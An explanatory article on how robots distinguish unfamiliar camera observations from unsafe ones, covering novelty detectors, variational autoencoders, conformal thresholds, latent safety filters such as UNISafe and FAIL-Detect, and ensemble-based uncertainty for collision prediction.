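# How robots can tell an unfamiliar observation from an unsafe one

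## Why an unfamiliar view is not the same as a dangerous one

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Inputs of the same kind as the training data are called in-distribution. OOD detection matters in robotics because a robot that steers by a learned model will eventually meet a scene that its training data did not cover, and nobody has tested what the model does there.

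*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a ground robot that uses a camera to avoid collisions. The robot trains in buildings with white ceilings and then enters one with black ceilings. Much of every image now differs from the training images, but the robot may well drive as safely as before, because the ceiling has no bearing on whether it hits anything. In one of the paper's simulated tests, a car trained among a fixed set of objects meets orange and white traffic cones, which were not in its training data. A cone usually fills fewer pixels than a ceiling, but the car can hit it.

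An observation can therefore be familiar or unfamiliar and, separately, safe or unsafe, which gives four cases. "Safe" here means the robot can carry out its planned actions without hitting anything.

| | Carrying on is safe | Carrying on ends in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar view | An empty corridor in the training building | A wall of the training building, straight ahead on the planned path |
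| Unfamiliar view | A corridor with a black ceiling | A traffic cone on the planned path |

A monitor is a component that runs beside the learned model and decides whether to let the model's output through. A novelty monitor decides by familiarity, which is the row of the table, but whether the robot crashes depends on the column. The monitor therefore stops the robot needlessly under the black ceiling and lets it drive into the familiar wall. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes the same two errors for image classifiers. Rejecting an unfamiliar input that the model handles correctly reduces availability, the system's readiness to do its job, while accepting a familiar input that the model gets wrong reduces safety.

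The robot's own collision model would normally catch the familiar wall. The worse case is an obstacle that the model mistakes for open floor even though the training images included many like it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic sign that the model failed to learn because its developers had tuned the training for the best overall score. In aviation, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes images that look valid and yield a confident output, although the internal features on which the network's answers normally depend are missing. Nothing in either case would trigger an alarm for unfamiliar images.

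Other monitors have different weaknesses. One that relies on the model's own confidence can accept the black ceiling, but it misses the cone if the model is confidently wrong about it. One that checks the model's internal features for signs of error would ideally accept the ceiling and flag the cone, but unusual inputs can affect those signs too. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, evaluated a novelty monitor and an error monitor on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The novelty monitor compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and quantity of edges with the ranges found in training. The error monitor compared the network's internal features with those recorded during correct detections.

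Under mild artificial noise, the network still got 68% of the images right, and the novelty monitor rejected practically all of them. Under strong noise, the network got 82% of the images wrong, and the error monitor accepted most of these, so 77% of all images were both wrong and accepted. On the 2,212 test images without added noise, the network got about 20% wrong. Each monitor caught only a fifth of those errors, but the novelty monitor needlessly rejected 15% of all images, compared with 7% for the error monitor.

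A wrong output also doesn't always lead to a crash. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) compares a delivery drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar breed of bird far away with one that fails to detect a nearby tree. Missing the tree is much more likely to end in a collision. Distance, speed and the planned path help determine which column of the table a moment belongs in.

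### The training distribution and its blurred edge

A training set is a finite sample from the training distribution, which covers all the images that the same camera might have recorded in the same buildings on the same sort of drive, some more probable than others. A new frame of a corridor the robot recorded in training is therefore in-distribution. The distribution can also have gaps. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a set of cat and dog photographs that lacks certain breeds. A dog of a missing breed is then out-of-distribution (OOD), although "dog" is a familiar class. Valdenegro-Toro adds that inputs just outside the training data are much harder to detect than inputs far from it.

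Nobody has found a sharp border between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a standard set of small photographs step by step, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. After the first step, the images have visibly changed, but the classifier still gets four in five right. Whether to count those images as OOD is a choice, and every experiment on OOD inputs involves a similar one.

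Classifying the type of change also doesn't reliably show whether an observation is unsafe. Dario and colleagues separate covariate shifts, which alter the form of the data through lighting, weather or the sensor, from semantic shifts, which bring in new content. This distinction seems to work for the black ceiling, a covariate shift, and the cone, a semantic shift, but it fails in other cases. Fog is a covariate shift that can hide a wall, while an unfamiliar poster is a semantic shift that no robot needs to stop for.

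### What a collision predictor does with a strange image

A collision predictor is a model that uses an image and a planned sequence of actions to predict whether and when the robot will crash. McAllister and colleagues used a version that takes one colour image of 64 by 36 pixels and 16 actions. It returns a prediction for each of the next 16 time steps, and these are used to calculate the predicted time to collision. The model was trained to match its predictions to a record of actual collisions. Because the actions are part of the input, it can predict from the same image that the car will crash if it goes straight on but not if it turns left.

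*DevGRU* (2026) uses a simpler predictor, which turns a single depth image (a record of distances instead of colours) into one collision probability. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) describes a more specialised network for drones flying among trees. It takes a compressed depth image and the drone's velocity and orientation, and estimates the likelihood of collision for each of a fixed set of candidate motions.

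None of these designs has a built-in way to withhold an output, so any image of the right size produces a number, possibly an extreme one. This is partly because of how common neural networks calculate their outputs. Many are built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a, within each. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains that the outermost regions extend indefinitely, so the network keeps applying the same formula there however far the input lies from any data.

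Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned this into a theorem about classifiers. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. From some point on, αx stays within one region, and there the gap between the scores of classes k and j is

α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j),

where v_k is the row of V that belongs to class k. The gap grows in proportion to α. The softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them, then pushes the leading class towards a probability of 1. This happens for almost every starting point x, provided that no region's V contains two identical rows, a condition that trained networks practically always meet. The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, however, and pixel values cannot. Hein and colleagues say themselves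 that it does not directly apply to images, so for a robot with a camera it explains a tendency and proves nothing.

Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and then fed it pictures of clothing. Its uncertainty was usually higher for the clothing, with an AUROC of 0.97, but it gave some of the clothing very low uncertainty. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one; 0.5 is guessing.) Robots that navigate by written instructions are much worse at signalling trouble. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) reports that signals taken from these systems' outputs predicted collisions with AUROCs between 0.301 and 0.673, several of them below chance.

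### Likelihood and the variational autoencoder

If the predictor's output cannot reveal that an image is strange, a second model might. A generative model learns how the training observations are distributed and can produce new observations or score given ones. The score is the likelihood p(x), the density that the model assigns to observation x. Practitioners usually work with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), −log p(x), which is higher for less typical inputs. They choose a threshold λ and flag any image whose NLL is at least λ. Valdenegro-Toro presents this rule as simple in principle but warns that estimating the density is a hard problem.

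The generative model that recurs in this subject is the variational autoencoder, or VAE. It has two halves. The encoder takes an image and returns a probability distribution over a few latent variables, written z, which are unobserved quantities that summarise the image. In the network that McAllister and colleagues built, 32 latent variables stand in for the 6,912 numbers of a small colour image. The decoder works in the other direction and turns a sample of z back into an image. Training adjusts both halves to maximise

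E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

To compute the first term, the model encodes an image, draws z from the resulting distribution and decodes it. The term is higher when the original image is more probable under the decoder's output. The second term penalizes the encoder's distribution q(z|x) for differing from a fixed reference p(z), a standard normal distribution in each latent variable. This keeps the encoder from giving every training image its own separate code. The two terms together never exceed log p(x), so the negative of their sum can serve as an approximate NLL. Because the decoder has learned only from training images, it tends to produce images that resemble them, whatever the encoder receives.

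### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a way to set thresholds

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or the sensors, and more data cannot reduce it. In Valdenegro-Toro's example of measuring a table with a ruler, each reading differs slightly, and taking a hundred readings does not make the next one less noisy. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. A classifier trained on one cat and a hundred dogs has high epistemic uncertainty on cats, and more photographs of cats would fix that. Sensor noise in a dark corridor gives the robot aleatoric uncertainty, and its uncertainty about glass doors is epistemic if the training data has too few of them. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to use an ensemble, which is several models trained separately for the same task, and measure how much they disagree.

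More data helps only if it is the right data. McAllister and colleagues point out that no matter how many images a robot collects from its training buildings, we can't tell from them how its predictor will handle images from a different source. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty learned in those buildings may also be wrong elsewhere.

Whichever score is used, someone has to choose the threshold for an alarm. Conformal prediction can set it from held-out data so that a chosen error rate holds for new data of the same kind. Sinha and colleagues describe the method's usual form, which builds prediction intervals that contain the correct answer with high probability. For a novelty alarm, one can compute the scores of 99 familiar frames that played no part in training and use the 90th smallest as the threshold. A new frame of the same kind will exceed it at most 10% of the time. Frames recorded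 just before collisions could instead be used to set a threshold that limits missed crashes. Either guarantee holds only if new frames are of the same kind as those used to set the threshold, and a building with black ceilings may already violate that condition.

### The intervention rule

An intervention is a moment at which the robot stops, asks for help or hands over to a fallback controller. In general form the rule is to compute a risk score from the image and the planned actions, and to intervene when the score crosses a threshold. McAllister and colleagues used the predicted time to collision, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and had the robot ask for help whenever

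μ − βσ < 2 seconds.

The number β sets how cautious the robot is. Suppose β is 2 and the predicted time to a crash is 3 seconds. If the standard deviation is 0.4 seconds, the left side is 3 − 2 × 0.4 = 2.2, and the robot drives on. If the standard deviation is 0.8 seconds, the left side is 1.4, and the robot asks for help because the prediction is less certain, even though the predicted time is the same.

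Raising β prevents more collisions but also interrupts more harmless driving. This trade-off exists at every setting because, in practice, the scores of harmless and dangerous moments overlap. At the most cautious extreme, the robot never crashes because it never moves, so the autonomy share, the proportion of time the robot runs without intervention, also matters. In a real building unlike the one it trained in, a plain predictor with no estimate of its own uncertainty averted 85% of crashes when the threshold left the car autonomous half the time, and 51% when it left the car autonomous nine-tenths of the time. These figures optimistically assume that every intervention succeeds. Sinha and colleagues note that a drone whose fallback is to land at once creates a new hazard when it is above a busy road.

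Needless interventions can slow a robot down even when they are harmless. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, built a robot that switches to a safe baseline behaviour in novel surroundings. In familiar surroundings, its neural network let it travel 50% faster than the baseline, but it loses that advantage whenever a false alarm triggers the switch.

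Researchers have taken four views of what the robot should do:

- Treat the unfamiliar as unsafe, and fall back on cautious behaviour whenever an image is novel.
- Rely on the predictor's own uncertainty, and intervene when the prediction is too doubtful to act on.
- Map the unfamiliar image onto familiar ones that might correspond to it, and run the predictor on those.
- Watch for errors and failures instead of novelty, and judge an input by whether the model handles it correctly.

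They differ on whether a generative model can recognise unfamiliar images at all, and on how many collisions each approach avoids relative to the autonomy it gives up. They also differ on whether the mapping can erase a hazard, for example by turning an image of a traffic cone into one of empty floor.

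## First view: treat the unfamiliar as unsafe

Some roboticists think a robot should become cautious whenever its surroundings are unlike its training data, even if nothing in them looks dangerous. They accept that the robot will sometimes slow down for a black ceiling. They argue that predictors are unreliable on strange images, so a forecast of "no collision" is weak evidence that the way is clear. McAllister and colleagues reject this view but agree on that point. *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that classifiers that sort outdoor terrain into passable and impassable also tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar ground, which can lead to catastrophic failure.

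A robot can't be trained on every hazard, because nobody can list them all. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how one trained robot arm failed at the simple task of putting a square on a peg. The square slipped out of the gripper early or late, landed on the peg at various tilts, or never left the table. A classifier trained on some of these failures may miss the others. Collecting examples of failure also takes time (one earlier team needed about 2,000 runs), and a fast-moving robot may destroy itself in the process.

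Simulation weakens this part of the argument. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, built a photorealistic digital copy of a robot's workspace and collected failures there without risking the hardware. But such a copy contains only the objects and disturbances that someone thought to include.

The remaining premise is that a crash is usually worse than a stop. *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* recommends using unusual images to trigger avoidance in settings where failure has serious consequences, because they might indicate a hazard that nobody foresaw. If a collision is as bad as 200 unnecessary stops, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance of a collision is above 1 in 200. The robot's record in a familiar corridor may show that the chance is lower than that, but it has no record in an unfamiliar one, and so no good grounds for driving on. The argument is weaker if stops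 also have serious consequences or if most of the places the robot visits are unfamiliar.

### Richter and Roy's novelty detector

The view took its modern form in work on fast indoor navigation. Conventional planners keep the robot within the part of the map it has already seen, which makes it slow. Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy built a planner that learned from experience and reached over 8 metres per second in cluttered indoor spaces it had not seen before. Richter's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* (2017), describes a learned model that estimates the probability of collision for actions that reach beyond what the robot can currently see. The model allowed collision-free driving at up to twice the speed of conventional planners. In situations unlike its training examples, it automatically falls back on a cautious prior estimate.

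That fallback was part of the statistical model. When Richter and Roy moved to raw camera images, they needed a neural network to predict collisions, and neural networks have no such built-in fallback. They doubted that ensembles and similar methods would give accurate uncertainty estimates for images very different from the training data, so they left the collision network unchanged and added a separate network to recognise novelty.

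The added network is an autoencoder, which works like a VAE but uses a single code for each image instead of a distribution. Training minimises the mean squared reconstruction error,

(1/K) Σ (x_k − y_k)²,

where x_k is the brightness of pixel k in the original, y_k is its brightness in the reconstruction, and K is the number of pixels. The error is usually larger for unfamiliar images. Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, describe the threshold. An image counts as novel if its error is above the 99th percentile of the errors on the training images. With 10,000 training images, for example, only the 100 worst reconstructions would exceed it.

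Richter and Roy tested their method on a model race car driving along hallways. The car drove 50% faster than the safe baseline, but only where the detector classified the images as familiar. A missed alarm is worse than a false one because it leaves the car driving fast on a prediction that may be meaningless.

The car can also learn from the places where it slows down, by collecting new images there and labeling them itself to train both networks. Richter's thesis describes deploying the system with no training. At first every place is novel, so the robot drives at baseline speed everywhere, but the set of familiar places grows with experience.

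But reconstruction error is a crude measure of novelty. Richter and Roy themselves warned that comparing pixels would not work well if the training images varied much more, as they do on real roads. Chen and colleagues illustrate one reason with two altered copies of a photograph, one brightened and one covered in random noise. The two copies have nearly equal squared errors, 90.6 and 91.7, although noise tends to disturb image-recognition networks more than brightening does.

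Chen and colleagues tried to make the detector ignore irrelevant scenery such as clouds and shop signs. They identified the pixels that contributed most to a steering network's output and trained the autoencoder on a map of those pixels instead of the full image. They also replaced squared error with a measure of structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches and equals 1 for a perfect match. When they trained the autoencoder on images from real roads, the average similarity was about 0.7 for new images from the same roads and almost zero for images from an indoor track for model cars. The detector flagged all 500 indoor images. However, real roads and an indoor track are easy to tell apart, and nobody drove a car with this detector, so the experiment does not show how often it would stop the car for something harmless.

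Reconstruction error can also miss small details that matter. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) gives the example of a robot arm inserting a part into a tight hole, where success and failure may differ by only a few pixels. A VAE's reconstruction error often did not reflect that difference.

### How a latent safety filter works

A detector that judges only the current image may also flag it as strange only after the robot is already in trouble. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a system that predicts whether an action will lead to an unfamiliar situation and, if so, chooses a different action.

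UNISafe extends the latent safety filter. A safety filter lets a robot's action through or replaces it with a safer one. A latent safety filter uses a world model, a learned model that compresses the robot's observations into a latent state z and predicts the next latent state, z′, from z and an action a. The training data is a fixed set of recorded runs in which every moment is labeled by whether a visible failure has occurred. A classifier learns a safety margin ℓ(z) from these labels, which is negative when state z is a failure.

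The margin describes only the present. A block that has begun to topple has not fallen yet, but it may be too late to save it. The filter therefore learns a safety value function V, defined by the equation

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }.

This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. Here the value is the worst margin the robot will encounter from now on if it always takes the safest action. Suppose the current margin is 0.8 but even the best action leads to a state with value −0.2. The current state then also has value −0.2: nothing has gone wrong yet, but failure is unavoidable. Because the equation takes a minimum, a later success cannot compensate for an earlier failure, as it can in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the value is a sum of rewards.

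In training, Seo and colleagues used a slightly altered version,

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) },

where γ is a number below 1 that makes repeated updates settle on a single answer. For the robot-arm tasks they raised γ gradually from 0.85 to 0.9999, which brings the result close to the original equation. The learning took place in sequences of up to 30 steps generated by the world model, so the arm did not have to practise near-failures in reality. It produced both the value function and a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest value.

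While the robot is running, another controller, such as a learned policy or a human operator, proposes an action. The filter predicts the next state and allows the action if that state's value exceeds a small margin δ. Otherwise it substitutes the fallback action. The filter can fail in situations the training data did not cover, because it still relies on the world model, which may predict a safe outcome for a dangerous action.

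### Adding unfamiliar transitions to the failures

UNISafe treats unfamiliar transitions as failures. A transition is a pair of a state and an action, so it can be unfamiliar even in a familiar scene if the robot takes an action there that the training data did not include.

To recognise such transitions, Seo and colleagues trained an ensemble of small networks (five for the robot-arm tasks) on the recorded runs. Each network takes the current latent state and action and predicts the next latent state as a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance. The variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, such as the randomness in how a block slides. Disagreement between the networks represents epistemic uncertainty, and UNISafe measures it with the Jensen-Rényi divergence:

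u = H(average of the K distributions) − average of the K separate values of H.

K is the number of networks, and H is a form of entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. UNISafe uses H(p) = −log ∫ p(z)² dz because it has an exact formula for normal distributions, which a robot can compute quickly enough while operating.

The subtraction removes the noise that all the networks predict. For example, two networks might each predict a single number, with means 2 units apart. If both predictions have a standard deviation of 1, they overlap only partly, and the divergence is about 0.38. With a standard deviation of 4, they overlap almost completely, and the divergence falls to about 0.03. Comparing only the means would give the same result in both cases.

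Conformal prediction then sets the threshold ε above which a transition counts as unfamiliar. Successive moments in one run depend on each other, so the calibration treats each run as a single data point. For the block task described below, it worked as follows:

1. Take 100 recorded runs that played no part in training.
2. For each run, find the level of u that 95% of its steps stay below.
3. Sort the 100 levels and use the 96th smallest as ε.

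A new run of the same kind then has at least a 95% chance of keeping at least 95% of its steps at or below ε. This limits false alarms on familiar data but not missed hazards, because the calibration runs contain no unfamiliar transitions from which to estimate how many the threshold misses. If the five networks agree on a wrong prediction, the transition counts as familiar.

The choice of threshold strongly affects how many hazards the filter misses. Seo and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer left or right or go straight. The training runs never entered the forbidden area, so every failure was unfamiliar. With the calibrated threshold, the value function correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, it correctly classified only 43% of the unsafe states.

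With ε in place, UNISafe replaces the original margin with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the state is a known kind of failure or if the transition leading to it is unfamiliar. The Bellman equation stays the same, so the value function now also tells the robot when it is about to lose its last chance to remain on familiar ground. If even the fallback action would lead to a transition with u above ε, the robot halts and asks for human help.

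Treating unfamiliar observations as unsafe helps most when the training data includes few failures. In another test with the simulated car, the researchers combined 1,000 safe expert runs with a varying number of random runs, some of which ended in failure. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of safe and unsafe states that each filter classified correctly. With 10 random runs, UNISafe reached 93% and the filter based only on labelled failures reached 79%. With 500, both reached 97%.

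### Results on blocks and a Jenga tower

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. A learned policy controlled the arm, and each filter ran from 1,000 random starting positions. The training data contained 3,000 runs, some safe and some unsafe. The table shows Seo and colleagues' results.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Out of time | Actions overridden |
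|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a simpler disagreement measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it overrode more than a third of the policy's actions to do so. Compared with the filter based only on labelled failures, its failure rate was 10 percentage points lower, but its rate of safe successes was only 4 points higher. Most of the extra failures it prevented became runs in which the arm neither dropped a block nor finished the task.

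The last row of the table shows why separating the two kinds of uncertainty matters. The version in that row measured the variance between the networks' mean predictions without separating out the noise. It had slightly fewer failures than standard UNISafe, but it ran out of time in 28% of runs because it intervened so often.

The pattern was similar with other controllers. For a policy that had learned by imitating 200 safe runs, UNISafe cut failures from 44% to 15% but raised timeouts from 4% to 28%. With blocks of varying size, weight and friction, it cut the original policy's failures from 52% to 22% and raised safe successes from 48% to 64%. Seo and colleagues also trained a policy with a penalty for unfamiliar transitions instead of using a filter. That policy failed in 63% of runs on the standard blocks. Adding UNISafe reduced this to 26%, but a third of the runs then timed out.

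In the hardware test, a robot arm had to take a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top without toppling the tower. The training data consisted of 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 runs in which the arm moved randomly without touching anything. Seo and colleagues took 50 sequences of actions that had knocked the tower over and replayed them through each filter. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with the filter that counted only labelled failures as unsafe.

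This is a large difference, but every replayed sequence was a known failure, so the test measures how well UNISafe stops bad actions, not how often it blocks good ones. In a separate trial, a human operator could tilt and slide blocks freely under UNISafe, which intervened when the operator tried erratic movements. The design assumes that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state and no unknown disturbance occurs while it works.

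### Detecting failures from successful runs alone

UNISafe still uses labelled failures where they exist. Xu and colleagues tested whether a robot can do without them. Their system, FAIL-Detect, monitors robot arms that learned by imitating human demonstrations. It treats successful runs as familiar and anything sufficiently unlike them as a probable failure.

FAIL-Detect works in two stages. First, it turns the latest observations, and in some versions the planned actions too, into a single novelty score. The researchers compared several scores and found two that worked particularly well:

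- **logpZO** uses a network that has learned to transform observations from successful runs into ordinary Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of the resulting noise vector, ‖Z‖². An unfamiliar observation should produce an unusually long vector, which has low probability under a Gaussian distribution.
- **Random network distillation (RND)** uses a network with fixed random weights and a second network trained to copy its outputs on successful runs. The score is the squared difference between their outputs, which tends to grow on inputs that the second network has not practised on.

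The logpZO score is related to likelihood, which can fail badly as a test of whether an image is familiar. But logpZO measures probability in the noise space rather than in the observation space, where probability is hard to estimate when observations contain many numbers.

In the second stage, conformal prediction sets a threshold that changes over the course of the task, because a score that is normal while the gripper closes may be suspicious while the arm is reaching. From a set of successful runs, FAIL-Detect calculates the average score at each time step, μ_t, and adds a margin, h_t. It raises an alarm if a new run's score exceeds μ_t + h_t. A new successful run of the same kind finishes without an alarm with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the false-alarm rate the user chooses. As with UNISafe, the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures.

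Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on two tasks with a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions in simulation, they moved the camera up 10 centimetres partway through a run. On the real robot, they crumpled the towel and placed a blue spatula next to it in the folding task, and replaced the white or grey cleaning towel with a green one in the spill task.

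The best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of failures that triggered an alarm and the percentage of successes that did not. These averages use whichever score turned out best in each setting, so a user who had to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy. In the 16 simulated comparisons of accuracy, logpZO ranked among the top three scores 11 times and RND 10 times.

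FAIL-Detect was also fast, taking about 0.04 seconds or less per time step to calculate the logpZO score. An earlier method called STAC, which checks whether a robot's successive plans agree, took 1.45 seconds because it generated 256 possible plans each time. In nearly all the simulated settings, STAC raised its alarms after the average successful run would have finished.

Many of FAIL-Detect's alarms coincided with visible mistakes, such as the gripper losing hold of the square or the arms dropping a hammer. An alarm at that moment is useful for a towel-folding robot, which can stop and ask for help, but too late for a robot driving towards a wall.

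### The charge of needless stopping

McAllister and colleagues call methods based only on novelty "overly pessimistic" because of cases like the black ceiling. Richter and Roy's design makes this pessimism less of a problem. Their robot slows down in a novel place instead of giving up, and the data it collects there makes the place familiar. A building with a black ceiling would then slow the robot only on its first visits.

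This answer works for a robot that has a safe slow mode and returns to the same kinds of places, but less well for one that is meant to do new things all the time. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) points out that general-purpose robot controllers, which follow written instructions, must handle tasks and surroundings not seen in training. Almost every job would count as novel for such a robot, so it could rarely leave its cautious mode.

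Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested FAIL-Detect on a real robot in unfamiliar conditions. Most versions performed worse when their thresholds came only from runs in familiar conditions, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. The researchers suggested that many of those successes were poor, with slow or jerky movements, and perhaps should count as failures. That is reasonable if the user cares about how well the robot folds the towel, but a jerky fold that harms nothing is not a safety failure. The researchers also recalibrated the thresholds with successful runs from the new conditions, but this means someone has to let the robot work there before the alarm is reliable.

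Seo and colleagues take a better approach, testing whether an action's consequences are unfamiliar instead of whether the scene looks unfamiliar. When they changed the colour of the target block in the Jenga tower, the ensemble's disagreement stayed below the threshold. The robot carried on, and the filter still corrected an operator who pushed the block dangerously to the right. When they changed the scene far more, the disagreement exceeded the threshold even for the fallback action, and the robot halted. These were individual demonstrations, and the researchers did not measure how often harmless changes cause a halt.

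## Second view: rely on the predictor's own uncertainty

If a collision predictor also estimated its own uncertainty, the robot might not need a separate novelty detector trained to model what images normally look like. The predictor's uncertainty is about collisions, so a black ceiling should in principle leave it almost unchanged, while a traffic cone on the planned path should raise it.

The uncertainty can also vary between actions, because the predictor takes the planned actions as input. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, trained a small network only on obstacles to the robot's right, then tested it with one on the left. The network wrongly labelled some collision courses as safe, but its uncertainty was high for headings towards the new obstacle. A robot can use this uncertainty to steer around the obstacle instead of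 stopping. Lütjens and colleagues prefer this to switching to a safety controller, which they say often produces abrupt and unpredictable driving.

### Averaging over many networks

Ordinary training settles on one set of weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Many other sets would fit the training data about as well, but they may give different predictions for a strange image. A Bayesian neural network takes all of them into account:

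p(y|x, A) = ∫ p(y|x, A, w) p(w|D) dw.

Here x is the image, A the planned actions, y the outcome (such as a collision), w a set of weights and D the training data. The posterior, p(w|D), is the probability of each set of weights given the data. The integral averages the predictions from all sets of weights, counting the more probable sets more heavily. The spread of those predictions represents epistemic uncertainty.

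Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a typical network, so researchers approximate it with a sample of networks. In a bootstrap ensemble, for example, they train each network on its own training set, drawn at random from the original and just as large. The same example can be drawn more than once, so each set contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The networks tend to agree where data is plentiful and disagree where it is sparse.

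Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, found that resampling the training data for each network made results worse, since neural networks usually benefit from more data. They instead trained every network on the full set and relied on random starting weights and a random order of examples to make the networks differ. They recommend five networks as a default.

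Dropout needs only one network. During training, it sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero, which discourages units from depending too much on each other. Engineers normally switch it off afterwards, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that leaving it on approximates Bayesian inference. The robot runs the same image through the network many times, with different units zeroed each time, and measures how much the predictions vary.

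The uncertainty estimate depends on the dropout rate, the probability that a unit is set to zero. *Which Model to Trust* (2021) points out that the rate should suit the data, so tuning it by hand is impractical when a robot keeps collecting new data. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) replaces each unit's on-or-off choice with a value between 0 and 1. The output then changes smoothly with the dropout rate, so training can adjust the rate along with the weights.

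*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. In the version that *BBQ-Networks* (2016) describes, the network stores a mean μ and a number ρ for each weight. The standard deviation is σ = log(1 + e^ρ), which is always positive. To make a prediction, the system draws every weight from its distribution and runs the resulting network. It repeats this to measure how much the predictions vary. Training adjusts μ and ρ so that the sampled networks fit the data while the weight distributions stay close to a distribution chosen in advance.

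All three methods vary the network, but a robot's input can also be uncertain. The drone in *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* has no GPS signal under the trees, so its estimate of its motion may be wrong. It runs its collision network on several slightly different estimates and combines the results.

### How disagreement triggers caution

Suppose five networks predict the time to collision in three scenes, and the robot asks for help when the mean minus twice the standard deviation is below 2 seconds. These numbers are invented.

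| Scene | Predictions (seconds) | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean − 2 × standard deviation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar corridor | 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1, 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.14 | 3.7 | Drive on |
| Black ceiling | 4.3, 3.9, 4.1, 3.6, 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.24 | 3.5 | Drive on |
| Traffic cone | 6.0, 5.5, 1.5, 5.0, 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.87 | 0.3 | Ask for help |

The mean is the same in all three scenes, so a robot that used only the mean would keep driving towards the cone. The method works here because two of the five networks correctly predict that a crash is close.

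### Learning from gentle collisions

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) used this kind of uncertainty to protect a robot while it was learning, in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*. A robot that learns from its own collisions has to collide sometimes, but the researchers wanted it to collide only at low speed until it could predict collisions well.

They combined bootstrapping with dropout. From a small greyscale image and a planned sequence of movements, each network produces a score f. The logistic function, L(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), turns this into a collision probability between 0 and 1. The robot uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate:

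L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f).

With λ set to 1 and a mean score of −4, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a collision probability of about 3%. A standard deviation of 3.5 raises it to about 38%. Kahn and colleagues measured the spread of f rather than of the probabilities because the logistic function hides disagreement between very low scores, such as −5 and −9, which both give probabilities below 1%.

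For each movement in a fixed set, the planner multiplies the pessimistic collision probability by the square of the robot's speed and adds a penalty for doing the task badly. It then chooses the movement with the lowest total. Doubling the speed quadruples the collision penalty, so the robot slows down when it is uncertain, without a separate safety controller.

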